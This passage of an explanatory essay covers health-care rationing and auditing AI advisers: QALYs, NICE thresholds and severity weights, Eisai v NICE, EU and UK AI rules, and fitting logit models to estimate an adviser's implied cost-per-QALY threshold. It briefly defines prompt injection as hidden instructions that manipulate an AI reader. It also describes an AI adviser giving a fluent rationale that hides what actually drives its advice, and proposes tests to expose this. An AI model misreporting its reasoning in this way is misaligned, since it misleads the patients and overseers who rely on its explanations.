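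In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services went further with a rule for organisations that receive federal health funding. They may not deny people care, or give them unequal access to it, by using any measure, assessment or tool that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. The rule also covers contractual arrangements, so a hospital could not avoid it by buying the tool from a software company. A later administration can withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a statute, so anyone deploying an adviser should check the current text.

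An adviser that applied NICE's method to Medicare coverage would break existing rules. Those rules do not ban QALYs from American research, and the federal provisions do not forbid every cost-effectiveness threshold. In February 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the ban on QALYs to all federal health programmes, but it did not become law in that Congress.

### Who gains and who loses

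A total of 100 QALYs could be one year of healthy life for each of 100 people or about four days for each of 9,000. These count equally in an unweighted calculation, but many people don't consider them equally valuable. NICE's extra weight for severe illness only partly addresses this objection.

Charlton, Lomas and Mitchell (2022), in *NICE's new methods*, point out that NICE applies the severity weight only to patients who gain from a new drug. Some of the patients who lose out may be just as ill, such as those who miss out on good palliative care. Treatment A, for example, adds 0.4 QALYs and, at £15,000 per QALY, takes 0.8 from other patients. With a weight of 1.7 on the gains alone, the net loss is 0.12 weighted QALYs. If the losers are equally ill and get the same weight, the net loss is 0.68.

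Past exceptions have caused large health losses for other patients. NICE used to give extra weight to drugs that extended life for people close to death. Charlton and colleagues cite an estimate that drugs approved this way between 2009 and 2011 gave late-stage cancer patients 12,401 QALYs a year but caused other patients to lose between 18,330 and 27,496. A society might accept that exchange as fair, but it would need to know about it first. NICE cannot weight the losses precisely without knowing which patients bear them, but it could test how the results change if those patients are, on average, somewhat ill themselves.

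Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis addresses the question more directly. The analyst divides the population into groups, for example by how deprived their neighbourhoods are, and estimates how many QALYs each group gains from a treatment. Estimating how many each group loses when the money comes out of other services is much harder. *Estimating Social Variation* assigns these losses by disease, so if a budget cut reduces respiratory care, the loss falls mostly on the groups with the most respiratory illness. The analyst can then report each group's net gain or loss, and show how much extra weight the worse-off would have to be given to change the verdict.

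A drug might produce 70 QALYs in the poorer half of the population and 30 in the richer half, at a cost that would have bought 110 QALYs elsewhere. If 60 of those would have gone to the poorer half and 50 to the richer, the poorer half gains 10 and the richer half loses 20. The drug fails a standard analysis, but someone who values a QALY for the poorer half at more than twice the usual rate would accept it. If 80 of the lost QALYs instead come from the poorer half and 30 from the richer, the poorer half loses 10 and the richer half neither gains nor loses, so the drug widens the gap between them even though it mainly treats poorer patients. This is a realistic possibility, since Cross and colleagues cite research suggesting that NHS cuts do more harm in deprived areas.

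The analyst still needs a threshold to convert the cost into 110 lost QALYs. The method also requires a second judgement, about how much inequality matters.

### New values for the same health

*NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) describes a change NICE made in August 2026 to how it values states of health. This will alter many ICERs even though nobody's health changed.

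NICE's old values came from a 1993 survey of the UK public. They belong to the 3L version of the EQ-5D questionnaire, which offers three answers to each of its five questions: no problems, some problems or extreme problems. The newer 5L version offers five answers to each, and so distinguishes 3,125 states of health instead of 243. Researchers had widely adopted the 5L, but it had no accepted set of British values, so analysts had to translate patients' answers back into the 3L. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics research, calls that workaround inferior to valuing the new states directly.

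The new values are generally higher, especially for people in poor health, and closer together. Suppose a patient scored 0.4 before treatment and 0.7 after it under the old values, and scores 0.55 and 0.75 under the new ones. A year of improved health now counts as 0.2 QALYs instead of 0.3, but an extra year of life in the untreated state counts as 0.55 instead of 0.4. The change therefore favours drugs that prolong life over those that only improve it.

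Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, reran the economic models from 39 past NICE decisions with the new values and left everything else alone. NICE summarised the results:

| Type of medicine | Number of ICERs | Median change in ICER |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | 12% lower |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | 9% lower |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | 11 | 59% higher |

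The bottom row includes drugs for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. Like these drugs, Treatment A improves quality of life without extending life. A 59% increase would take its ICER from £30,000 to nearly £48,000, far above NICE's range. Cross and colleagues write that the change will raise the assessed benefits of new medicines, but it lowers them for drugs that improve quality of life without extending life.

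NICE warns that the 59% comes from a small sample of drugs with tiny QALY gains, so a modest price cut could lower many of these ICERs again. It expects no significant harm to patients' access, partly because of confidential price data that outsiders cannot check. For treatment A, the extra cost would have to fall from £12,000 to about £7,600 to restore the old ICER.

The new values are probably better than the old, since they rest on more recent preferences and do not need translating. But economists estimated the £15,000 threshold before these values existed, so comparing it with an ICER based on the new values mixes QALYs from two different scales. The NHS's losses need recalculating too. On the new scale, the loss from cutting services that mainly relieve symptoms may be smaller, and the loss from cutting services that save lives may be larger.

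Old and new QALYs will also coexist for years. In its consultation, NICE proposed to use the new values only for evaluations that start after the change, and not to reopen past recommendations solely because of it. An AI adviser that ranks treatments by their published ICERs could therefore put a migraine drug from 2024 ahead of an equally good one from 2027 only because their QALYs were calculated with different questionnaire values. The adviser should also record which set of values each figure uses, along with its programme and period.

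### What members of the public concluded

NICE says it wants its methods to reflect the values of society, and in 2025 it paid The Social Agency, a research agency, to find out what people think about giving extra weight to severe illness. The agency recruited 30 members of the public from a range of backgrounds for four workshops between July and September, which lasted ten hours in total. Of the 30, 23 attended all four. Participants questioned experts with differing views, talked to two members of NICE committees and acted as a committee themselves.

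Before the workshops, hardly any participants knew that the NHS gets no extra money when NICE approves a drug. Many at first supported giving extra weight to severe illness. Once they learned that other patients would lose care to pay for it, they became less comfortable and wanted NICE to use the weight sparingly, for highly effective treatments. Some reasoned that limited money should do the most good. Others thought it unfair for people to lose out because their condition was milder.

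Their choices between four imaginary treatments did not match NICE's weights. A drug for pancreatic cancer qualified for extra weight, but they gave it the lowest priority on average because it would add only two months of life, mostly for people over 70. Many gave a fairly high priority to an asthma treatment because it would help so many people, even though it did not qualify for extra weight.

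Most of the group found QALYs useful. A few thought a single number oversimplified people's lives, and several wanted the quality weights to come from patients with the condition. They found the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 arbitrary.

The dialogue's 23 participants cannot represent the country, and the organisers did not claim that they could. NICE also helped to shape the design and materials, although 17 of the 20 people who answered a final questionnaire agreed that the workshops were fair and balanced. Larger surveys may give different results. NICE's report on the dialogue cites an OHE study that found the public would give priority to patients at much lower levels of severity than NICE does. That study collected only quantitative data, so it could not explore people's reasons. The dialogue is better evidence of how people's views change when they learn where the money comes from.

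The group was inconsistent about the threshold. Some participants wanted NICE to raise it in line with inflation so that patients would not miss out on new drugs, but the group also worried about what other patients would lose if spending rose. The organisers had told them about the threshold only as background, and it was outside the scope of the discussion.

They were surprised and often frustrated that NICE does not know which services will lose money when it approves a drug. Some concluded that it could not make an informed, ethical decision without this knowledge.

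## What accountability for a rationing decision requires

The members of the public who questioned NICE's experts disagreed among themselves about severity and the threshold, as economists and philosophers do. Somebody still has to decide whether the NHS pays for a drug like lenacapavir. In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how American health insurers chose which new treatments to cover. They argued that people who disagree about principles may still agree on a fair way to decide, and called their proposal accountability for reasonableness.

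### Fair process without agreed principles

Daniels and Sabin started from disagreements that no theory of justice has settled, such as how much priority the worst-off should get, or when small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few. A patient who loses out may never accept the principle behind the decision. She can still accept the decision as legitimate, they thought, if the process meets four conditions:

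- Publicity: the decision-maker publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people could accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: a regulator, or the organisation itself, makes sure that the process meets the other three conditions.

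*Accountability for reasonableness*, a reference article, describes the theory as a middle path between "explicit" and "implicit" rationing. The decision-maker must give its reasons but does not have to fix its principles in advance. On this view, a health system doesn't need a cost-effectiveness threshold, but if it bases a decision on one, it should include the threshold in its published reasons.

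Two committees could both meet the conditions, publishing their reasons and hearing appeals, and still reach opposite verdicts on treatment A. Daniels and Sabin could accept this because they wanted legitimate decisions and did not expect a single right answer. But the builder of an AI adviser can't determine from their theory which threshold to use.

Which reasons count as relevant also depends on who counts as fair-minded. Someone who believes that a disabled person's added year of life must never count for less than anyone else's may refuse to accept a QALY total as a relevant reason. A committee could engage with this view or treat it as outside the discussion, and the theory offers little guidance on which to do.

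The most serious problem for rationing is that appeals come from one side. Suppose a committee wrongly refuses ten treatments and wrongly approves ten others. Companies and patients will appeal against the refusals, but hardly anyone will appeal against the approvals, because the patients who lose care as a result don't know they are the ones affected. Correcting only the refusals raises spending on new treatments, even if every successful appeal was right. Giving whoever hears the appeal an estimate of the health lost elsewhere at least makes them aware of those patients.

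Finally, the published reasons for a decision may not be the real ones. A committee can publish reasons other than the ones it acted on, and a language model can produce a fluent rationale for almost anything it recommends. Reading the rationale will rarely expose this, so a better test is to change the facts of the case and check whether the recommendation changes.

### Four questions for an AI adviser

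Daniels and Sabin wrote their conditions for organisations in which people make the decisions, so somebody usually chose the trade-off between cost and health. With an AI adviser, perhaps nobody did. A language model might advise against treatment A because the hospital's instructions mention a tight budget, or because its training data included a lot of NICE guidance, without anyone having decided that £30,000 is too much for a QALY. For an AI adviser, the four conditions therefore become four accountability questions:

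1. Who set the trade-off?
2. Can those affected see it?
3. Can they test and challenge it?
4. Who must answer for it and can change it?

The relevance condition raises the question of who set the trade-off, because people can defend a reason only if someone chose it. The publicity condition requires that everyone affected can see the trade-off, including patients who lose care and those who hope to gain it. The appeal condition requires a way to challenge the advice, which is of little use to people who cannot test how the adviser reached it. Revision and enforcement require someone who answers for the trade-off and can change it. A hospital that has to defend a supplier's software but cannot alter it meets only the first part of that requirement.

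NICE's technology appraisals do fairly well on these questions. Ministers answer for any threshold range that they direct NICE to use, and NICE answers for each recommendation. The range is public, though the public can't see some of the calculations because they involve confidential prices. Companies can test the economic models and appeal.

### Eisai v NICE: a model nobody could rerun

NICE had to make its models easier to test after the drug company Eisai took it to court. NICE had recommended a class of Alzheimer's drugs for milder cases, but later restricted them to patients with moderately severe disease. Eisai, which held the UK licence for one of the drugs, wanted to check the economic model behind the change. NICE gave it a read-only copy, so Eisai could see the formulas and data but could not change an assumption to see how that affected the result.

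This would hardly matter for a simple calculation. Anyone who thinks that treatment A's benefit lasts three years instead of two can work out that it gives 0.6 QALYs, at £20,000 per QALY. A real economic model has too many linked calculations to rework this way.

In May 2008 the Court of Appeal decided that NICE had acted unfairly by not giving Eisai a working copy of the model used in its appraisal. Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* explains that the model was central to the appraisal and that Eisai might have been able to criticise it, but only with a working copy. NICE had argued that checking the model's quality was its own job. According to Casemine's *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*, the court replied that companies must be able to test a model's reliability themselves to comment on it properly. NICE also said that it owed confidentiality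 to the academic institution that built the model, but the health secretary had commissioned and paid for it, and NICE had already sent out read-only copies under confidentiality agreements.

NICE's last objection was that releasing working copies could add two or three months to an appraisal. Lord Justice Richards thought this mattered little because the process was already long. NICE's openness about everything else did not help its case either. He wrote, in the judgment quoted in *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health*, that this openness "cuts both ways", because it also showed how important the exercise was.

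The court left the guidance in force. It ordered NICE to give everyone it was consulting the working model and 42 days to comment, as PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reported. NICE failed to get permission for a further appeal and accepted that it must release working models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

Someone challenging a decision based on an AI adviser that nobody can rerun would be worse off than Eisai, which could read the formulas. Nobody can simply read a cost-effectiveness threshold from a language model's parameters, so the main way to find the trade-off is to run the model on altered cases. Suppliers can make that impossible by withdrawing an old version. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. An appellant can learn very little from one saved answer if the adviser recommends against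 treatment A in seven runs out of ten.

Eisai needed to change the inputs and see the outputs. A hospital could let appellants do the same, without handing the software over, through a website running the exact version that gave the advice. Appellants should be able to run each altered case several times.

The case does not prove that English law requires any of this, because it concerned consultation on national guidance and the judges stressed that fairness depends on context. They also distinguished an earlier case in which a public body did not have to disclose internal advice. A health authority might argue that its AI adviser's output is no different from an official's memo, though that argument gets weaker the more a decision depends on the adviser.

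Agreeing to confidentiality can also cause trouble later. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd, R (on the application of) v National Institute*, another company complained that NICE had withheld an economic model. NICE answered that it wanted to disclose the model but had promised confidentiality to the owner of essential data. A contract for an AI adviser should therefore give the buyer the right to let outsiders test the adviser.

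### Child B and the duty to explain priorities

The courts have given less help to patients challenging a local refusal. *R v Cambridge Health Authority, ex p B* (1995) concerned a ten-year-old girl whose leukaemia had returned. Her father had found a doctor willing to give her more chemotherapy, which would cost £15,000 and had a 10 to 20% chance of success. If it worked, she could have a second bone-marrow transplant for £60,000, with similar odds. The doctors who had treated her believed more treatment would cause suffering with little chance of benefit and was not in her interests. The health authority refused to pay.

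The authority gave inconsistent accounts of the role of money. Ron Zimmern, its doctor in charge of buying outside care, wrote to the father that any decision would not be made "on financial grounds". He later told the court that he had also considered whether the treatment would be an effective use of limited resources.

Mr Justice Laws quashed the refusal. He said that where a child's life might be saved, an authority must "do more than toll the bell of tight resources" and explain its priorities. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. Sir Thomas Bingham held that courts cannot judge how best to allocate a limited budget, and that it would be unrealistic to make an authority produce its accounts and point to another patient who would go without treatment if the child were treated.

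Bingham was right about patient C, since even NICE cannot identify the patients who lose out, but an authority can explain its priorities without knowing who they are. The two chances of success multiply to between 1% and 4%. Most patients would never reach the transplant, so the expected cost was £21,000 to £27,000, or between £675,000 and £2.1 million per success. If success meant about 24 QALYs after discounting, the cost was roughly £28,000 to £88,000 per QALY in 1995 prices. This calculation leaves out the suffering that worried her doctors and assumes a successful transplant would have given her a normal lifespan. Still, an authority could have published such a figure and said whether it considered the cost too high, and her father could have disputed it.

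*Resource Allocation and the Duty to Give Reasons* says that the extent of the duty to explain remains an important question despite the reversal. The NHS Constitution now promises patients an explanation when the local NHS refuses to fund a treatment that they and their doctor think is right, but it doesn't say that the explanation must include a trade-off between cost and health. The commissioner of an AI adviser therefore can't rely on the courts to reveal that trade-off, and has to arrange in advance for it to be disclosed.

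### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include emergency patient triage and decisions by or for public authorities about who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and registration. A high-risk system remains in that class even if a clinician reviews its output.

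The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would classify a system that shares out limited hours of home care among eligible people as high-risk. The same would apply to a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application for care, even though the handler makes the final decision. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, would be exempt if the handler must review what it provides. In emergency departments, a system that decides the order of patients would be high-risk, but one that estimates healing times for managing beds would fall outside the emergency rule. There is no timetable for adopting the guidelines, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

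These rules protect people whose own eligibility or priority is at stake. Advising a national body on whether to fund a drug probably falls outside both high-risk uses because it involves judging a product, even though the advice may affect far more patients. The draft explicitly leaves out systems that assess companies' claims for reimbursement. Private health insurers are another gap, because the separate high-risk category for health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing but does not mention decisions about which treatments to pay for.

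Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, even if a human made the final decision. It does not guarantee an appeal or a chance to rerun the system, and it does not help patients who lose care because of a decision about somebody else.

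It is also unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only one chapter of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed, so a patient who demanded an explanation today might well be told that no system is high-risk yet.

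The Act's duties for high-risk systems mostly don't apply to an adviser that a supplier puts into service before those duties take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A public hospital that installs a triage system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to make it comply.

### Rules in the UK, and NICE's own

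The UK relies more on disclosure. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments and some of their agencies publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The record describes what the tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The government only encourages other public bodies to do the same, so a hospital might publish nothing about the software that orders its waiting list. The record also describes the tool in general, but a patient who wants to appeal needs to know what it did in her case.

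The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised the UK's rules on automated decisions. If an organisation makes a significant decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement, that person has the right to receive information about it, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the outcome. The rules are stricter when the decision uses health data. But they do not apply if a clinician or official gives the AI's advice real consideration, however strongly it influences them. Laws in some American states go further and allow only a clinician to make certain refusals. The UK rules also do not cover decisions about whether to fund a drug for everyone, because those are not about an identifiable person.

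NICE's position statement, *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, comes closer to funding decisions. Companies and external assessment groups that use AI in their evidence must declare this, explain why they chose the method and report how people were involved. They remain accountable for everything they submit. NICE wants them to present more explainable methods first where those would be adequate, and to have the AI's results validated externally. If they use AI to estimate how much better one treatment is than another, they must test how far the result depends on their assumptions and compare it with results from other methods. NICE also asks for evidence of protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to manipulate the AI that reads it.

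These requirements are sensible, but they cover only the evidence, not the trade-off. A company must declare that it used AI to extract data from its trials, but the statement does not cover AI advice to a committee on whether £30,000 per QALY is acceptable. The requirements also apply to those who submit evidence to NICE, not to NICE's own use of AI.

### What a record of AI advice must hold

None of these rules guarantees that patients or companies will have what they need to appeal against AI-assisted rationing. Whoever commissions an AI adviser should therefore have it save a record whenever its advice informs a decision.

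| The record should hold | What an appellant can do with it |
|---|---|
| The facts and prices given to the adviser, with their sources | Correct a wrong diagnosis or an out-of-date price |
| The exact version, instructions, settings and documents used | Rerun the case and change one fact at a time |
| The full advice, and how often repeated runs agreed with it | See whether the result was partly chance |
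| Any threshold and modifiers applied, who set them, when and for which programme | Argue that the adviser applied the wrong rule, or take the rule up with those who set it |
| If nobody set a threshold, the results of tests for an implied one | Challenge a trade-off that nobody chose |
| The main assumptions, and how far the advice depends on them | Offer better evidence where it would matter |
| The extra cost and the estimated health lost by other patients | Dispute the estimate, and let the appeal panel weigh those patients' interests |
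| Who made the decision, whether they followed the advice, and why | Find the person who must answer for it |
| Where and by when to appeal, and who can change the adviser | Get this decision reviewed and future ones changed |

Patients should be able to see their own record in full. The public needs the AI adviser's rules and the results of tests on it, without anyone's medical details. If a drug's price is confidential, an independent reviewer can check the calculation with the real price and report whether using it changes the advice.

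The organisation must keep the record, and a working copy of the adviser, for as long as anyone can appeal. Storing text is cheap, but keeping an old AI model running may not be. A hospital that runs its own copy has more control than one that relies on a supplier to host the model, which may be unable to keep the old version running unless its contract provides for this.

The record should also include the adviser's explanation of its advice, as part of its output rather than as proof of how it reached its recommendation. An adviser may write that it considered only the clinical benefit and still recommend against treatment A whenever the price rises. An appellant with a working copy of the adviser can detect this by changing only the price.

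## How to measure the trade-offs an AI adviser makes

Changing only a treatment's price shows whether cost affects an AI adviser's recommendation. Estimating how much health the adviser would give up to save money requires many such changes and statistical analysis. Economists have long used this method to infer people's trade-offs from their choices. Applied to an AI adviser, it gives an implied threshold, the cost per QALY that best explains the adviser's recommendations.

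### From recommendations to an implied threshold

An auditor starts by writing cases, each describing a group of patients, their current care and a new treatment, and asks the AI adviser whether to fund the treatment. One case might describe a treatment that adds 0.4 QALYs for £12,000, and a second the same treatment at £8,000. Other pairs would change the health gain, the patients' ages or how ill they are. Cost and health gain should vary independently, because if more expensive treatments always added more QALYs, the auditor couldn't tell which of the two had changed the recommendation.

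The adviser answers each case several times, and the auditor fits a choice model to the answers. The usual kind, a logit model, works with the odds of a recommendation: the probability that the adviser recommends the treatment divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose this formula fits best:

log of the odds = 2.0 × QALYs gained − 0.08 × extra cost in thousands of pounds

Each QALY adds 2.0 to the log odds, and each extra £1,000 subtracts 0.08. One QALY therefore offsets 2.0 ÷ 0.08 = 25 lots of £1,000, so the implied threshold is £25,000 per QALY.

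The implied threshold of £25,000 doesn't show how consistent the adviser is. If both coefficients were ten times larger, the threshold would be the same, but the adviser's recommendations would be much more consistent. The table shows how often each version of the adviser would recommend treatment A at various prices.

| Extra cost of treatment A | ICER (per QALY) | Coefficients 2.0 and −0.08 | Coefficients 20 and −0.8 |
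|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | £10,000 | 62% | 99% |
| £8,000 | £20,000 | 54% | 83% |
| £10,000 | £25,000 | 50% | 50% |
| £12,000 | £30,000 | 46% | 17% |
| £20,000 | £50,000 | 31% | Under 1% |

The adviser in the third column barely has a meaningful threshold, because it would recommend treatment A at £50,000 per QALY in almost a third of runs and reject it at £10,000 in more than a third. Anyone who publishes an implied threshold should include a table like this.

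A real fit also includes a constant for any general leaning towards or against new treatments. If the constant is −0.4, the adviser is evenly balanced on treatment A at a cost of £5,000 (£12,500 per QALY), and on a treatment that adds 4 QALYs at £95,000 (£23,750 per QALY). A mild general reluctance therefore counts most against treatments with small benefits, although dividing the coefficients still gives £25,000 per QALY for both.

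Extra terms in the formula can reveal modifiers that nobody wrote down. If a QALY adds a further 1.4 to the log of the odds when patients are severely ill, the implied threshold for those patients is 3.4 ÷ 0.08, or £42,500. The adviser gives their QALYs a weight of 1.7, the same as NICE's highest severity weight. An American hospital could check in the same way whether an adviser values added years of life less when patients have a disability, which federal rules may forbid.

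Many advisers will read clinical notes or trial reports that give no QALY figure, so a refusal of treatment A could have two explanations. The adviser may be applying a threshold below £30,000 per QALY, or it may have underestimated the benefit at 0.2 QALYs, which would put the cost at £60,000 per QALY. To find out which, the auditor can ask it to estimate the health gain in a separate conversation and use that estimate in the formula. Better evidence would correct an underestimate, but somebody with authority over the threshold has to deal with a disagreement about how much to pay for a QALY.

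### What can make the estimate unreliable

The method can easily go wrong, as a study of hotel bookings shows. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave language models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. They fitted a logit model and divided each feature's coefficient by the price coefficient to find how much each language model would pay for that feature. The results were usable for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for four smaller models, because those tended to pick whichever room came first or appeared to prefer higher prices.

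Even the usable results depended on how the choice was presented. When the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms, Llama's valuation of a harbour view fell from 511 to 193 Hong Kong dollars, and GPT-4o's rose from 116 to 365. Shortening the description of the hotel's club roughly halved all three models' valuations of access to it. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled Gemini's valuation of the view and more than quadrupled those of the other two models.

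That last result is a concern if an adviser reads companies' submissions, because a drug company might gain several thousand pounds of apparent value per patient by describing its product's benefits at greater length. Protection against prompt injection wouldn't help, since the company wouldn't need to hide instructions in the document. An auditor can test for this by giving the adviser the same facts in a plain version and a promotional one.

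Information about the user had a still larger effect. Without any, Gemini's choices implied a value for club access of about 850 Hong Kong dollars. The implied value rose to about 92,600 when the prompt said that the guest was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything. When the prompt described a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. The instructions for a hospital's adviser may well mention a tight budget or a duty to do the best for each patient, and either phrase could change the implied threshold substantially. Testing the bare model is therefore a poor way to predict the trade-offs that a hospital's adviser built on it will make.

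If one fact predicts every answer perfectly, a logit model has no finite solution, so Reusens and colleagues could not estimate one for Gemini's behaviour with the student. The same would happen with an ideal adviser that always applied a £25,000 threshold. The auditor can instead raise the price of a treatment in small steps until the recommendation changes. If the adviser accepts treatment A at £9,900 and rejects it at £10,100, its threshold lies between £24,750 and £25,250 per QALY. An adviser that never changes its answer, however high the price, has no threshold.

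An estimate can also be too imprecise to use. Suppose the cost coefficient of −0.08 has a standard error of 0.02. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to −0.04, so even if the QALY coefficient is exactly 2.0, the implied threshold could be from about £17,000 to £49,000. ICERs with tiny health gains are unstable for the same reason. Adding cases near the suspected threshold improves the estimate more than running each case more often, which may not help much. Ten identical answers to one case carry hardly more information than one, and an auditor who counts them as ten independent observations will report much too narrow a confidence interval.

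### Money against years of life

No published study appears to have measured a language model's cost per QALY. The closest is *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which compared GPT-5.4 with about 2,900 Americans. The people and the model read pairs of short biographies and chose which life they would prefer. The researchers randomly varied the income and the age at death, from 60 to 90, in each biography to calculate how much income people and the model would trade for a longer life.

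GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, but it was less accurate about how people trade income against longevity. The published coefficients imply that when it answered immediately, it valued longevity, relative to income, about 45% more highly than people did, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it valued longevity more than twice as highly as people did, a gap too large to be due to chance. Turning on reasoning, a setting that a supplier might change to save money, therefore raised the value it placed on longevity by more than half.

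These figures can't be used as a cost-effectiveness threshold. The biographies describe a person's own income and lifespan, and the model was prompted to answer as an American would. A payer, however, spends a shared budget, so money spent on one patient is unavailable for others. The study does show that a language model's choices can reflect a fairly regular exchange rate between money and life, so it would be reasonable to look for one in an AI health adviser.

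### How models choose between patients

Other experiments have tested how models share out scarce care, but none varied cost and health gain in a way that would give a threshold. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the subject of expensive drugs. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case offered a choice between two medically defensible actions that served different values: patient autonomy, patient benefit, avoiding harm, or justice. When justice conflicted with another value, every model favoured justice, choosing the option that served it between 57% and 70% of the time.

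The researchers concluded that models put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. But their definition of "equality" concerns whether very expensive therapies, such as one at $2 million a year, are justifiable when they take a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that rejected such a drug to protect the budget would therefore count as favouring equality, and so could a NICE committee that rejected it because of its ICER. The result may mean that models reject some treatments as too expensive, which is different from favouring equal shares for everyone. Because the price didn't vary within a case, the study can't show whether the models would have accepted the same drug at $1 million.

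Zhao and colleagues also found that the models' priorities varied with who was making the decision. For the three GPT models they analysed, the odds of siding with the patient's autonomy were nearly six times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. This matters for an adviser that serves both NICE-style committees and doctors, but the evidence is weak because the researchers compared different cases, which probably differed in other ways too, rather than changing the decision-maker within a case. They call their comparison on justice unreliable because it rests on 324 answers about committees, 27 about medical teams and 6 about individuals. Those six answers probably come from just two cases, each answered by three models. Each model also answered each case only once.

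Abstract experiments on fairness suggest that language models favour high total value. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro how much each person in a group valued several objects, then asked the models to divide the objects fairly. The models achieved 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value but did badly on a standard test of envy, which checks whether anyone would prefer another person's share even after one object is removed from it. On average, the most envious person valued their own share at only 17% to 36% of the value they placed on the other person's reduced share. A standard algorithm passed the envy test every time while achieving 86% of the highest total.

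So the word "fair" in an adviser's instructions may produce something close to unweighted QALY maximisation, with little regard for who gets the QALYs. Cookson and colleagues got closer to the distribution they wanted by giving the models a mathematical objective and leaving out the word "fairness". Even then, Claude prioritised the total. These models are old and the objects had nothing to do with health, but an auditor could easily run the same comparison on a current adviser, with and without the word "fair".

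Two experiments on kidney transplants seem to contradict each other. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, some with and without extended reasoning, on cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly. The models blamed that patient for the behaviour as much as people did, averaging 4.43 out of 5 against 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually said to choose at random. Extended reasoning made most models blame the patient more, but it didn't make them more likely to give the kidney to the other patient.

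*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) had found almost the reverse in older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models hardly ever used an option to flip a coin, while people used it fairly often. Offering other ways to express indecision, such as "I need more information", made little difference. When patients differed only in how much they drank, the models mostly chose the lighter drinker.

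The wording probably explains much of the difference. Dickerson and colleagues described each patient with a short list of facts, such as age, drinks per day and number of dependants, and asked who should get the kidney. In the later study, Hosseini and colleagues described one patient as receiving treatment "on the basis of Patient B's negative attribute" and asked whether that was fair. This wording makes a choice based on drinking look like discrimination. They got similar results when they repeated the test with each question in a separate conversation, so the earlier questions were not the main cause. Neither study tested the wording directly, and they used different sets of models.

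A health system might prefer to ignore patients' past drinking, regardless of what most people would do. An adviser might follow this rule when a case is worded as an ethics question but break it when the same facts appear as a row in a table. An auditor's test cases should therefore look like the ones the adviser will get in use.

The kidney study also found that some models made no trade-offs. Dickerson and colleagues compared eight types of patient, each young or old, a light or heavy drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People generally favoured the young too, but they would choose an older patient in better health over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. If DeepSeek's rule held for small age differences, an adviser that followed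 it would give a one-year difference the same weight as a fifty-year one. An exchange rate fitted to that adviser's answers would be meaningless.

Models can also answer consistently where doctors disagree. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared how 25 American physicians and 12 models answered 50 ethical dilemmas, putting each dilemma to each model ten times. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of all 50 dilemmas, and it was no less consistent on the ones that divided the physicians most.

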